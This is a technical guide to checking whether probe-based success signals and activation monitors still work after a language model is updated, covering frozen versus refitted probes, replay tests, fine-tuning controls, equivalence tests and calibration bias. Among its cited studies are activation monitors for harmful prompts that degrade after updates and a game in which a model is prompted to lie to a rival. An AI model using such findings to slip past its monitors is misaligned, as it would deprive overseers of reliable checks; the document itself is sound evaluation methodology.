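After an update, a signal may match outcomes less well because the candidate's hidden states have moved away from those the probe was trained on, because the candidate writes different attempts, or because the team changed the probe or the tests along with the model. A single before-and-after figure combines these effects, so a team needs comparisons that change as little as possible at once.

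### Two models and two probes

Engineers can carry a probe across an update by freezing it, which means applying the predecessor's probe unchanged to the candidate, or by refitting it, which means training a new probe on the candidate's own hidden states and outcomes. Many teams also revise the recipe, for example by moving to another layer or collecting more labels. To find out how much the recipe contributes, they must also use the new recipe to fit a probe on the predecessor, which gives a grid of four cells. The AUROCs below are invented, and each uses the outcomes of the model in that row, on tasks not used to train any of the probes.

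| | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Candidate | 0.66 (frozen) | 0.74 (refitted) |

| Contrast | Value | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate minus predecessor, old probe | −0.09 | The total change if the team replaces the model and leaves the probe alone | The same tasks and grading for both versions |
| New minus old probe, on the predecessor | +0.03 | The effect of the probe revision | Test tasks that are new to both probes |
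| Candidate minus predecessor, new probe | −0.04 | The change in the information that this kind of probe can decode | Equally good fits on both models, and attempts that are equally hard to tell apart |
| New minus old probe, on the candidate | +0.08 | Misaligned readout, or what the frozen probe misses | The same recipe and the same target for both probes |

The total change (−0.09) equals the effect of the revision (0.03) plus the change in decodable information (−0.04) minus the misaligned readout (0.08). The last assumption fails in this example because the recipe also changed. If the revision adds 0.03 on either model, only 0.05 of the 0.08 comes from misalignment. The team could check this by refitting on the candidate with the old recipe.

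A team that ships the new model and the new probe together might compare only the old pair with the new pair, which are opposite corners of the grid. It would see the AUROC fall from 0.75 to 0.74 and conclude that the update changed very little, even though the update lowered the AUROC by 0.04 and a better probe recipe recovered most of that loss.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports results for three of the four combinations of probe and checkpoint, using probes that predict a model's performance on benchmark tasks. A probe fitted on checkpoint 400k of the model Apertus-8B had a mean squared error of 0.080 on that checkpoint and 0.138 on checkpoint 2,627k. A probe fitted on the later checkpoint had an error of 0.109 on that checkpoint, so refitting removed about half of the increase. The remaining increase doesn't necessarily mean that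 the later hidden states contain less information, because squared error also depends on how much the outcomes vary, which may have changed between checkpoints.

### Rotation, loss and other reasons for a gap

When a frozen probe does badly on a candidate and a refitted probe does well, the update may have rotated the hidden states, leaving the information intact but in a direction that the old probe does not use. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes while a model trained on a coding reward. The probes were for an item that the model has to recall from its prompt, not for success. The frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one, and they caution that this difference is not enough to distinguish rotation from loss of information.

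An update that moves the evidence of success can produce the same grid as one that only erases part of it. Suppose one coordinate of the predecessor's hidden state predicts success with an AUROC of 0.85, and another is a noisier copy with an AUROC of 0.75. The old probe puts all its weight on the better coordinate. One update might erase that coordinate and leave the copy unchanged. Another might move the evidence to a third coordinate, adding some noise, and leave the original two with no information. In both cases, the frozen probe drops to 0.50 and a refitted probe reaches 0.75.

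With success probes, a gap can open even if the hidden states stay the same, because the target, the model's success rate, can change. In Case B of the previous section, the signal on every task was unchanged, but the candidate solved more tasks. A refitted probe would have a lower calibration error than the frozen one, because it would be fitted to the candidate's success rates, while the frozen probe still estimates the predecessor's.

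The refitted probe may also have learned to predict something else. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B under 15 system prompts without changing its weights, fitted probes on ally trials and tested them on rival trials. The probe fitted under one prompt was frozen and compared with probes refitted for each of the other 14. On those 14 prompts, the refitted probes' AUROCs for the true bit ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, even though both had classified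 held-out ally trials perfectly. A success probe could likewise be tracking task length if, say, the short tasks in its training data all succeeded and the long ones all failed.

Refitting probes is sometimes a better choice than freezing them. In another test, Jayabahu applied probes from the version of the game that states the bit to a version in which the model must infer the bit from a comparison. The frozen probes fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted results side by side.

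Researchers can test for rotation more directly by running both versions on the same texts, fitting a map from the candidate's hidden states back to the predecessor's, and giving the mapped states to the frozen probe. If a map that can only rotate and reflect restores the probe's old performance, rotation or reflection of the hidden states is enough to explain the loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar analysis for probes of stored content in a model that was still training. Rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery required a map that also stretched or skewed the space.

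Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used such maps on probes for harmful prompts and personal data, with random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts as controls. Both controls made the probes much worse, so the maps' success was not an artefact of fitting. For a success probe, realignment can at best restore the predecessor's estimates, which may be wrong for the candidate.

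Testing the new probe on the old model is another useful check. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, but it compares successive passes of one model through the same layers instead of two checkpoints. A probe fitted on the first pass transferred poorly to the fourth, which could have meant that the representation had changed. But probes fitted on later passes scored at most 0.07 lower on the first pass than a probe fitted there. The researchers' simplest explanation was that the first pass has a weak signal, and a probe fitted on a weak signal performs poorly everywhere.

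If refitted probes also fail, this shows only that this kind of probe, with this many labels, could not find the information. In one such case, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* draws the natural but stronger conclusion that the information is gone.

### Replaying stored text

The grid does not specify which text the models process. In a replay comparison, both versions process the same stored text. In a fresh-attempt comparison, each version makes its own attempts at the same tasks, and the verifier grades them separately.

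*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used replay to compare base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Both versions of each model read the same German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them. Authorship does not depend on which model reads a text, so Laubrock could score both versions against the same labels. Probes separated human from AI texts well, but post-training made the models' own answers less sensitive to the difference on average. Since the texts were identical, that decline must come from how the models processed them.

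Replay works equally well for success when the stored attempt is complete, because whether a finished patch passes the tests doesn't depend on which model reads it.

An unfinished patch is different because its value depends on the model that will complete it. For example, a team might have stored 100 half-finished patches with the predecessor's outcomes. The table gives the Brier scores of the stale signal and the correct one, using the earlier success rates of 40% for the predecessor and 70% for the candidate.

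| Signal | Scored against the stored outcomes | Scored against the candidate's own outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (stale) | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The stale probe looks better when judged against the stored outcomes, so a team that selected probes this way would keep choosing the one that describes the old model.

The team can get the right target by letting the candidate finish each stored patch several times and grading the results. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) scored success probes against a similar quantity, the share of the model's own completions that were correct. Even with 16 completions per patch, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.125 if the true success rate is one half. The predecessor also wrote the stored beginnings, so some may be situations the candidate would rarely reach on its own.

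### Making fresh attempts

Fresh attempts by the candidate measure whether its signal matches the success of its own work, which is what matters in deployment. The disadvantage is that the probe's reading of the hidden states and the candidate's behaviour change together. If the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.70, the probe may have become worse at reading the hidden states, or the candidate may have stopped making the mistakes that were easy to recognise.

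For finished attempts, the team can tell whether a decline in the signal's AUROC comes from the change in model version or from the change in attempts by running each version on the other's attempts too. Suppose the AUROC on the predecessor's attempts is 0.75 when the signal is read from the predecessor and 0.74 when it is read from the candidate, and that the corresponding figures on the candidate's attempts are 0.71 and 0.70. About 0.04 of the 0.05 decline then comes from the attempts. The check is imperfect because a probe fitted on text that a model wrote itself may do worse on text from elsewhere.

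Deployment decisions should rely more on fresh attempts than on replay. Replay takes less compute and is more precise, but it is mainly useful for finding the cause of a problem that fresh attempts have revealed.

### Labels that belong to the prompt

Much of the published evidence about updates concerns probes for harmful prompts, for which replay is sufficient. Duan fitted probes on two base models, updated the models, ran the same held-out prompts through them and scored the frozen probes against the original labels. This is legitimate because a request for help with a crime is harmful whichever checkpoint receives it. In symbols, a harmfulness label is a function of the prompt alone, whereas a success label depends on a response $s_T$ that the model $M$ generates:

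$$y_{\text{harm}} = g(x), \qquad y_{\text{success}} = r(s_T), \quad s_T \sim M(\cdot \mid x).$$

An update changes $M$, and therefore the distribution of success labels, but not $g$. The share of harmful prompts in a fixed set cannot change, so nothing like Case B can happen to a harmfulness probe. Results for these probes can show how far an update moves the hidden states, but not what happens when the outcomes change too.

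A label's name can be misleading about its type. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe used labels from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. Despite the probe's name, these labels also describe the prompts rather than the model's behavior, so they stay valid after an update. If they had recorded whether the base model refused, fine-tuning it to refuse more often would have made some of them wrong. Jayabahu's game includes both types of label. The task fixes the secret bit and the prescribed answer, but a researcher has to record the model's actual answer again for each version.

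### What to hold constant

Seven things should be the same for both versions, because a change in any of them can look like drift.

| Hold constant | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A harder or more uniform set changes the AUROC |
| Verifier version | A stricter test suite lowers the success rate at every signal value |
| Prompt template | Different surrounding text changes the hidden states |
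| Sampling settings | More random word choice produces different attempts and outcomes |
| Attempts per task | If any of four tries may succeed, a 50% chance per try becomes 94% |
| Label budget | A probe with more training labels is usually more accurate |
| Held-out split | A probe looks too good on tasks from its own training data |

A new verifier can noticeably change the pass rate even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a revised test suite accepts 5% of wrong attempts instead of 20% and still rejects 5% of right ones. If half the attempts are right, the pass rate falls from 57.5% to 50%, by the earlier formula for verifier errors. The team should therefore run the new suite on the predecessor's stored patches rather than reuse the old verdicts.

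Templates can matter even more. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for the truth of factual statements on Qwen3-14B, then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents to give it an unusual behaviour. For one fine-tuned version, the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.968 under a plain prompt, and from 0.978 to 0.835 in the format used for serving, without a system prompt. The apparent drift is more than four times as large in the serving format, and a team that tested the original model with the plain prompt and the fine-tuned one in the serving format would find an even larger drop.

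The same truth probe shows why a held-out split is needed. Its AUROC was 1.000 on the statements used to fit it, but averaged 0.947 when it was trained on three topics and tested on a fourth. Comparing a predecessor's score on the fitting data with a candidate's held-out score would show a drop of about 0.05 even if the model had not changed.

Related items should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Laubrock kept each human text together with all the AI texts derived from it, and Silva and colleagues similarly grouped attempts at the same coding task. The layer also has to be chosen using data outside the test set. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their older results because they had picked the best layer by test accuracy. For a fine-tuned candidate, the test tasks must also be absent from the fine-tuning data. Duan kept the two separate for the safety and privacy updates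 and searched for verbatim overlap.

The number of labels is easier to match. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), for example, compares truth probes on base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3 using equal numbers of labels. Teams should also save an identifier with every task and attempt. Ravulapalli and Chadha could count the errors of each type at successive checkpoints but could not trace which trials had changed type, because the saved records had no identifiers.

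### Controls for fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can make the fine-tuning appear responsible for effects that almost any disturbance to the model would have had. Several controls help rule this out.

The simplest comparison is between two runs of the same checkpoint. In a replay, the two runs should agree except for small numerical differences between machines. Fresh attempts vary much more. The predecessor in the previous section's example failed 500 of its 1,000 tasks. If the chance of success on each task equals its signal, a second run of the same checkpoint would solve about 196 of those 500 through random sampling alone. A team that tested a candidate only on tasks the predecessor had failed could mistake this for an improvement of 39 percentage points.

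Many teams fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. An adapter with zero training steps normally adds nothing, so any difference it makes must come from the software that loads and runs it. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code models, used a similar check on trained adapters. Switching the adapter off had to restore the base model's output byte for byte, and switching it on had to change the output under the same random seed. The second requirement guards against reporting no effect when the adapter never loaded. Duan compared adapters that run alongside the model with the same adapters merged into its weights. The median difference in AUROC was 0.0000, which suggests that the damage to the probes came from the new weights rather than from how the software served them.

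A placebo goes further by imitating the adaptation without its useful content. *Form, Not Content?* used a placebo adapter with the same training objective, amount of data and number of steps as the real one. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) used a placebo with models of brain recordings, not language models. On one dataset, adapting a model raised a probe's AUROC by 9.2 points on a scale of 100, and adapting it to noise raised it by 7.6. The fixed recipe had also left the probes undertrained. With properly tuned probes, adapting this model changed the AUROC by between −0.5 and +1.7 points.

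When a team changes only the prompt, not the weights, padding of the same length can serve as a control. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found that even padding that wasn't optimised for the task shifted the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and made probes transfer less well. A decline in a frozen probe's performance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything in particular.

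Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Nutter and colleagues did this for the model whose truth probe score fell from 0.978 to 0.835. Two more seeds gave 0.842 and 0.827, so the decline is about ten times the spread between runs. A decline of 0.01 in a single run would have been weak evidence of a real change, because it is smaller than that spread.

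Tests on unrelated tasks show whether a change is specific to the subject of the fine-tuning. The probe behind these figures got worse on statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, although the fine-tuning covered none of these subjects. If a team fine-tunes a model on one programming language and its success probe declines just as much on mathematics, a general shift in the hidden states is a more likely cause than anything the model learned about that language.

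### Three unsound comparisons

**Reporting the gap between a refitted and a frozen probe as model drift.** This gap measures how much a team would gain by refitting. To measure drift in the deployed signal, the team should compare the frozen probe's results on the predecessor and the candidate. Suppose that the AUROC on the candidate is 0.80 with a refitted probe and 0.75 with the frozen one. If the frozen probe also scored 0.75 on the predecessor, its signal ranks attempts as well as it did before the update. The refitted probe might be better only because it had 10,000 labels where the frozen one had 2,000, in which case a new probe with 10,000 labels would probably reach 0.80 on the predecessor too. In Jayabahu's experiment, the gap was as large as 0.906 on a model whose weights never changed.

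Comparing published scores from different task sets can be misleading, because the choice of tasks can affect a score more than the update does. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, a probe fitted on checkpoint 500k of OLMo-3-32B and tested on checkpoint 656k had an AUROC of 0.815 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 0.707 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across six probes fitted on checkpoints 100k to 600k, the overall AUROC at checkpoint 656k varied only between 0.747 and 0.769. The difficulty of the tasks also matters. David's early probe had a higher AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard problems than within the hard half. If one paper reported the mixture for a predecessor and another reported only hard problems for its successor, readers could infer a large decline where there was none. Running both versions on the same tasks avoids this problem,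 but if the predecessor is no longer available, published scores cannot replace it.

**Comparing only the tasks that both versions solved** leaves AUROC undefined, because the set contains no failures, and makes calibration misleading. If the calibrated predecessor from the earlier example ran twice, it would solve about 304 of the 1,000 tasks both times. The mean signal on those tasks would be 0.68 and the success rate 100%, so a perfectly calibrated signal would look 0.32 too low. The selection also removes the most important errors. If a candidate fails 100 tasks that its predecessor solved, and its signal is 0.8 on each, the comparison excludes all 100.

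Other ways of selecting by outcome have similar problems. Ravulapalli and Chadha counted how often a probe identified the correct item on trials that Pythia-1.4B had answered wrongly. The probe did so for 75 of 330 errors early in training and for 225 of 272 at the end. They point out that the model made its errors on different sets of trials at the two checkpoints, so some of the rise may reflect which trials the later model still got wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty but requires questions with both kinds of answer. Only 74 questions qualified for one checkpoint, and they were not the same questions that qualified for the other, so the researchers could not attribute the difference in results to the checkpoints.

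A team should choose its tasks before it sees either version's outcomes. If it wants a subset of similar difficulty, it can pick tasks by human difficulty ratings, or by success rates from an earlier run that it leaves out of the comparison.

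## Deciding whether a difference is material

At release time, a team has a fixed set of tasks, graded attempts from both versions, and a measured difference that is partly noise. It can ship the candidate with the existing signal and threshold, repair the signal first, or keep the predecessor. To choose, the team needs to know how large a change must be to matter and whether its data can rule out a change of that size.

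### Deriving the margin from costs

The materiality margin should come from what errors cost. Suppose that reviewing a patch costs 20 dollars and always finds a fault, and that a faulty patch that skips review costs 100 dollars to repair. Skipping review pays if the expected repair cost is below the cost of the review. With review cost $r$ and repair cost $L$, this happens when the success probability exceeds

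$$p^* = 1 - \frac{r}{L},$$

which is 0.8 here. If a cautious team sets its threshold at 0.83, the candidate's signal can overstate success by up to 0.03 before the team starts to accept patches that it should have reviewed. That gives a margin of 0.03 for overstatement. Understatement by 0.03 would send patches with a true success rate of up to 0.86 to review, where the team spends 20 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 14. The team might tolerate more error in that direction.

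A team can also set margins for the threshold errors. Under the rule, each accepted failure costs 100 dollars and each review costs 20 dollars. If the team can tolerate an extra dollar per attempt on average, the share of attempts that are accepted and fail can rise by 1 percentage point, or the share sent to review can rise by 5 points, but not both. If each accepted failure cost 1,000 dollars, the same budget would allow a rise of only 0.1 points in accepted failures.

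*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, likewise recommends basing the margin on a concrete criterion, such as a service agreement, rather than on a round number. Another common heuristic is to use half a standard deviation. For paired differences with a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives a margin of 0.25, more than eight times what the costs above justify. The standard deviation measures how much results vary between tasks, which doesn't affect what an error costs.

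The team must choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one just wide enough to pass. A team without a margin can still report the smallest one its data would support. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) works out when such a report is valid, but someone still has to decide whether the reported margin is small enough.

### Three different claims

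A team can claim that it detected a difference, that it did not detect one, or that any difference is smaller than the margin. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that any difference is smaller than the margin, because a team can miss a large change if its sample is small or noisy.

To show that a change is within the margins in both directions, the team needs an equivalence test. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the change is at or above the upper margin and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower margin. With each test at the 5% level, both reject their hypotheses exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction, which suits AUROC because better ranking is not a problem. Calibration usually needs the equivalence test because errors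 in either direction cost money.

The table shows how the claims combine for a margin of 0.03. For simplicity, a difference counts as detected if the same 90% interval excludes zero.

| 90% interval for the change | Difference detected? | Shown smaller than 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 to 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 0.005 to 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.020 to 0.060 | No | No |
| 0.010 to 0.050 | Yes | No |
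| 0.040 to 0.080 | Yes | No, shown larger |

The case in the second row occurs in practice, though it can look contradictory. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so there was probably a difference, but it was too small to matter by that standard.

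Treating a failure to detect excessive harm as evidence that the harm is within tolerance can lead to the release of a much worse model. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, studied rules for replacing a model when performance must not fall by more than a tolerance on any of several groups of tasks. In one calculation, the true fall in performance is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the candidate unless it detects excessive harm would release it 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the time. More noise makes the first rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder.

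They also simulated a candidate that was slightly beyond the tolerance on one of 32 groups, with 512 examples per group. A rule that released the candidate unless harm was detected let it through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test and 41% for a check that the estimates were within tolerance. These results concern a model's performance, but the same reasoning applies to a signal.

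### The paired analysis

The basic analysis compares the two versions task by task. It works for fresh attempts as well as for replay.

1. For every attempt, subtract the outcome from the signal. A signal of 0.6 on a failure gives an error of +0.6, and a signal of 0.7 on a success gives −0.3. If a version made several attempts at the task, average its errors.
2. Subtract the predecessor's error from the candidate's. If the predecessor's error was +0.6 and the candidate's is −0.3, the difference is −0.9. A positive difference means that the signal has become more optimistic relative to outcomes.
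3. Average the differences over all $n$ tasks to get $\bar d$, and calculate their standard deviation $s_d$. The standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$.
4. Compute the 90% interval, $\bar d \pm 1.645\, s_d/\sqrt{n}$, and check whether it lies inside the margins.

Suppose 2,400 tasks give an average difference of 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.0102 and the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.025, so the team has shown that the change is smaller than 0.03. If 400 tasks gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.033 to 0.049. The team would not have detected a difference in either case, but only the larger sample supports keeping the signal as it is.

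Pairing helps because some tasks produce similar errors in both versions, and these cancel in the subtraction. If each version's errors have a standard deviation of 0.443, as the predecessor's did in the earlier example, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 0.63 when the versions are tested on separate task sets. With paired tasks and a correlation of 0.36 between the versions' errors, it falls to 0.5, so the comparison needs about a third fewer tasks for the same precision.

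Errors can cancel and leave an average near zero, as in Case C. To check for this, the team can divide the signal's range into bands beforehand, set the error to zero for attempts outside a given band, and repeat the four steps for each band. The margin must be smaller for each band, because an error of 0.03 in a band with 30% of attempts contributes only 0.009 to the overall average.

Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Suppose a team has eight attempts at each of 500 tasks, and differences within a task have a correlation of 0.5. The 4,000 differences provide only as much information as about 890 independent ones, and treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.1. Averaging within tasks, as in step 1, avoids this error.

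For statistics that are not simple averages, the team can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. It should draw whole tasks with replacement and keep all attempts by both versions together. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples whole patients in the same way, keeping each patient's images together. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, derive a formula that serves the same purpose for accuracy, sensitivity and other measures based on counts of right and wrong decisions. In their simulations, methods that ignored the grouping underestimated the uncertainty.

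**AUROC.** Each AUROC compares every success with every failure, so there is no per-task value to average. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) explains that the standard paired test, named after DeLong, estimates how two AUROCs vary together from their shared positive and negative examples. This test fits a replay of finished attempts, where both versions score the same successes and failures. It doesn't fit fresh attempts, where a task may be a success for one version and a failure for the other. The unpaired form doesn't fit them either, because the two versions attempted the same tasks and, as *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes, that form assumes independent data. Bootstrapping over tasks works for both replays and fresh attempts. In every resample, the team computes each version's AUROC from its own outcomes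 and subtracts the earlier version's AUROC from the candidate's. The candidate is non-inferior if the lower limit of the interval for this difference is above the negative of the margin.

The team can measure threshold errors by counting them. Suppose that, out of 2,000 tasks, both versions accept a failing patch on 60, only the predecessor does on 30, and only the candidate does on 54. The candidate's rate of accepted failures is then 1.2 percentage points higher (24 in 2,000), and the 60 shared errors do not affect this difference. McNemar's exact test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses for proportions measured on the same items, gives the probability that 84 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 30. That probability is about 1%, so the team has detected a difference.

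The difference may still not be material, because its 90% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.95 points and the margin from the cost calculation was 1 point. The extra cost could be anywhere from $0.45 to $1.95 per attempt, so the team needs more data or a better signal. These rates are shares of all tasks. If the team instead measured the share of failures that were accepted, the denominator would differ between versions when their outcomes differed, and the team would need the bootstrap or the formula from Hong and colleagues.

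### How many tasks the team needs

For an equivalence test with margin $m$, and with no true difference between the versions, the number of tasks is approximately

$$n = \frac{s_d^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{m^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the level of each one-sided test, $1-\beta$ is the power, meaning the chance that the test succeeds, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. The formula splits $\beta$ in half because the estimate can miss on either side. With a margin of 0.03, a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5% level and 80% power,

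$$n = \frac{0.25 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}380.$$

The standard deviation of 0.5 is plausible. If the signals stayed the same and a quarter of tasks changed outcome, equally often in each direction, the paired differences would have this standard deviation. A pilot run can provide a better estimate.

| Question, at 5% level and 80% power | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Equivalence within 0.05, no true difference | 860 |
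| Equivalence within 0.03, no true difference | 2,380 |
| Equivalence within 0.03, true difference of 0.01 | 3,860 |
| Equivalence within 0.01, no true difference | 21,400 |
| Non-inferiority within 0.03, no true difference | 1,720 |

Repeating attempts on the same tasks can partly substitute for adding new ones. If all the variation came from random sampling, making four attempts per task with each version would cut the number of tasks needed from 2,380 to 595, but the number of attempts to grade would stay the same. Repeated attempts also wouldn't reduce any variation from real changes on individual tasks. Adding new tasks is therefore better unless suitable ones are scarce.

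These numbers assume that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also give a test that assumes only that tasks are independent and that scores have known limits. With this test, about 20,000 tasks are enough for a margin of 0.03 on a difference in accuracy, against 1,720 in the table. For the signal's error, which can change by as much as 2 in either direction, about 80,000 are enough. In their experiments with a small digit classifier, which used 35 to 37 test images per class and a tolerance of 0.03, the test rejected every update, including those from a run that improved average accuracy. A rejection means only that there was too little evidence to accept the update.

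### The bias of expected calibration error

Comparing the two versions' expected calibration errors can mislead, because a binned estimate is usually positive even when the signal is perfectly calibrated. Each bin's observed success rate differs from the true one by chance, and taking absolute values prevents these differences from canceling out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found large apparent errors with 200 examples and 15 bins.

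The size of the bias depends on the circumstances. The table gives the expected result, calculated from the binomial distribution, for attempts divided equally among ten bins.

| Signal and outcomes | Attempts | True error | Expected binned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, success rates near 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Calibrated, success rates near 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Calibrated, success rates near 0.9 | 200 | 0 | 0.05 |
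| Signal 0.1 too high, success rates near 0.5 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A team that tested the predecessor on 2,000 attempts and the candidate on 200 could see the measured calibration error triple even if calibration hadn't changed. Equal sample sizes don't solve the problem. If an update raised success rates from around 0.5 to around 0.9 and the signal rose to match, the measured error would fall from 0.09 to 0.05 even though calibration hadn't improved. If the signal drifted by 0.1, the measured error would rise by only about 0.03, because the bias is largest when the signal is well calibrated. Subtracting one error from the other would therefore hide most of the drift.

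The number of bins also matters because errors can cancel inside wide bins. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe an image classifier whose estimated calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, the estimate changed by up to 0.02, two-thirds of the margin in the running example, as the number of bins increased from 5 to 50.

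For the squared version of the error, there is a simple correction. If bin $k$ contains $n_k$ attempts, a share $w_k$ of the total, with mean signal $p_k$ and observed success rate $\hat q_k$, the corrected estimate is

$$\sum_k w_k\left[(p_k-\hat q_k)^2 - \frac{\hat q_k(1-\hat q_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared gap is due to chance. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number itself. The correction does not detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

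Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, which uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. When they used calibration error to choose among correction methods for ten image classifiers, the standard estimate agreed with their best reference estimate in three cases and the new one in seven. But the new estimator assumes that higher signals mean higher success rates, which is reasonable for a classifier's own confidence but may not hold for a frozen probe on a new model. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction on one part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest, so a poor fit makes the estimate too low instead of too high.

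Significance tests for calibration, such as Chatterjee and Barber's test and the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, check whether one signal is perfectly calibrated, so a predecessor could just pass and a candidate just fail with almost no difference between them. The Hosmer–Lemeshow result can also depend on the number of groups, as it did for a cohort of 70,000 patients in Ebrahim's *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression that tolerates a few corrupted records* (2026). For a release decision, the paired errors by band are easier to interpret. The paired change in Brier score is a useful supplement because it is an ordinary average and needs no bins.

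### Several layers, subgroups and metrics

The correction for multiple tests depends on whether the candidate must pass all of them or any one of them. If it must pass a non-inferiority test in every subgroup, each test can use the full 5% level. An unacceptable candidate fails the requirement in at least one subgroup, so it can pass overall only if that subgroup's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give this proof, which does not require the subgroups to be independent.

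Requiring a candidate to pass an equivalence test in every subgroup lowers power. With five separate subgroups and 80% power in each, a candidate with no true difference would pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,730 tasks per subgroup instead of 2,380. Few teams have that many, so they should reserve formal tests for subgroups where a failure would change the decision and report the rest as exploratory.

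A team that reads the signal at 40 layers and keeps whichever layer passes has 40 chances to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. At least one passed an uncorrected 5% test in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A team that has already chosen its layer on separate tasks does not need this correction.

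If deployment depends on both the signal's ranking and its operating point, both must pass. If the team uses the signal only to choose among attempts at the same task, good average calibration can't compensate for poor ranking.

Before looking at the release results, the team should write down the tasks, verifier version, decision metric, margin, layer, signal bands, sample size and what happens if the test fails. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the predecessor after a failure and testing any repaired candidate on fresh data or with a sequential design planned in advance. Otherwise the team could keep adjusting the candidate until it passed by chance. The same restriction applies to repeated looks at live data, which need their own methods.

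Differences within the allowed margin can also accumulate. Ten successive updates that each make the signal 0.03 more optimistic would add up to 0.30, even if every update passed the comparison with its immediate predecessor. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version would reveal this drift.

### Labelling only where the versions disagree

Grading thousands of attempts can be expensive, especially if people do it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce the cost of answering the related question of whether an update has lowered a model's accuracy. If both versions give the same answer to an input, they are both right or both wrong, so that input cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy. If they disagree on a fraction $\rho$ of inputs, accuracy can have changed by at most $\rho$.

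The method, called DISCERN, first runs both versions on unlabelled inputs and estimates $\rho$. If the upper confidence limit for $\rho$ is below the tolerance, it certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise it collects labels for a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With a total error level of 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of never issuing a false verdict, however often the team checks the results.

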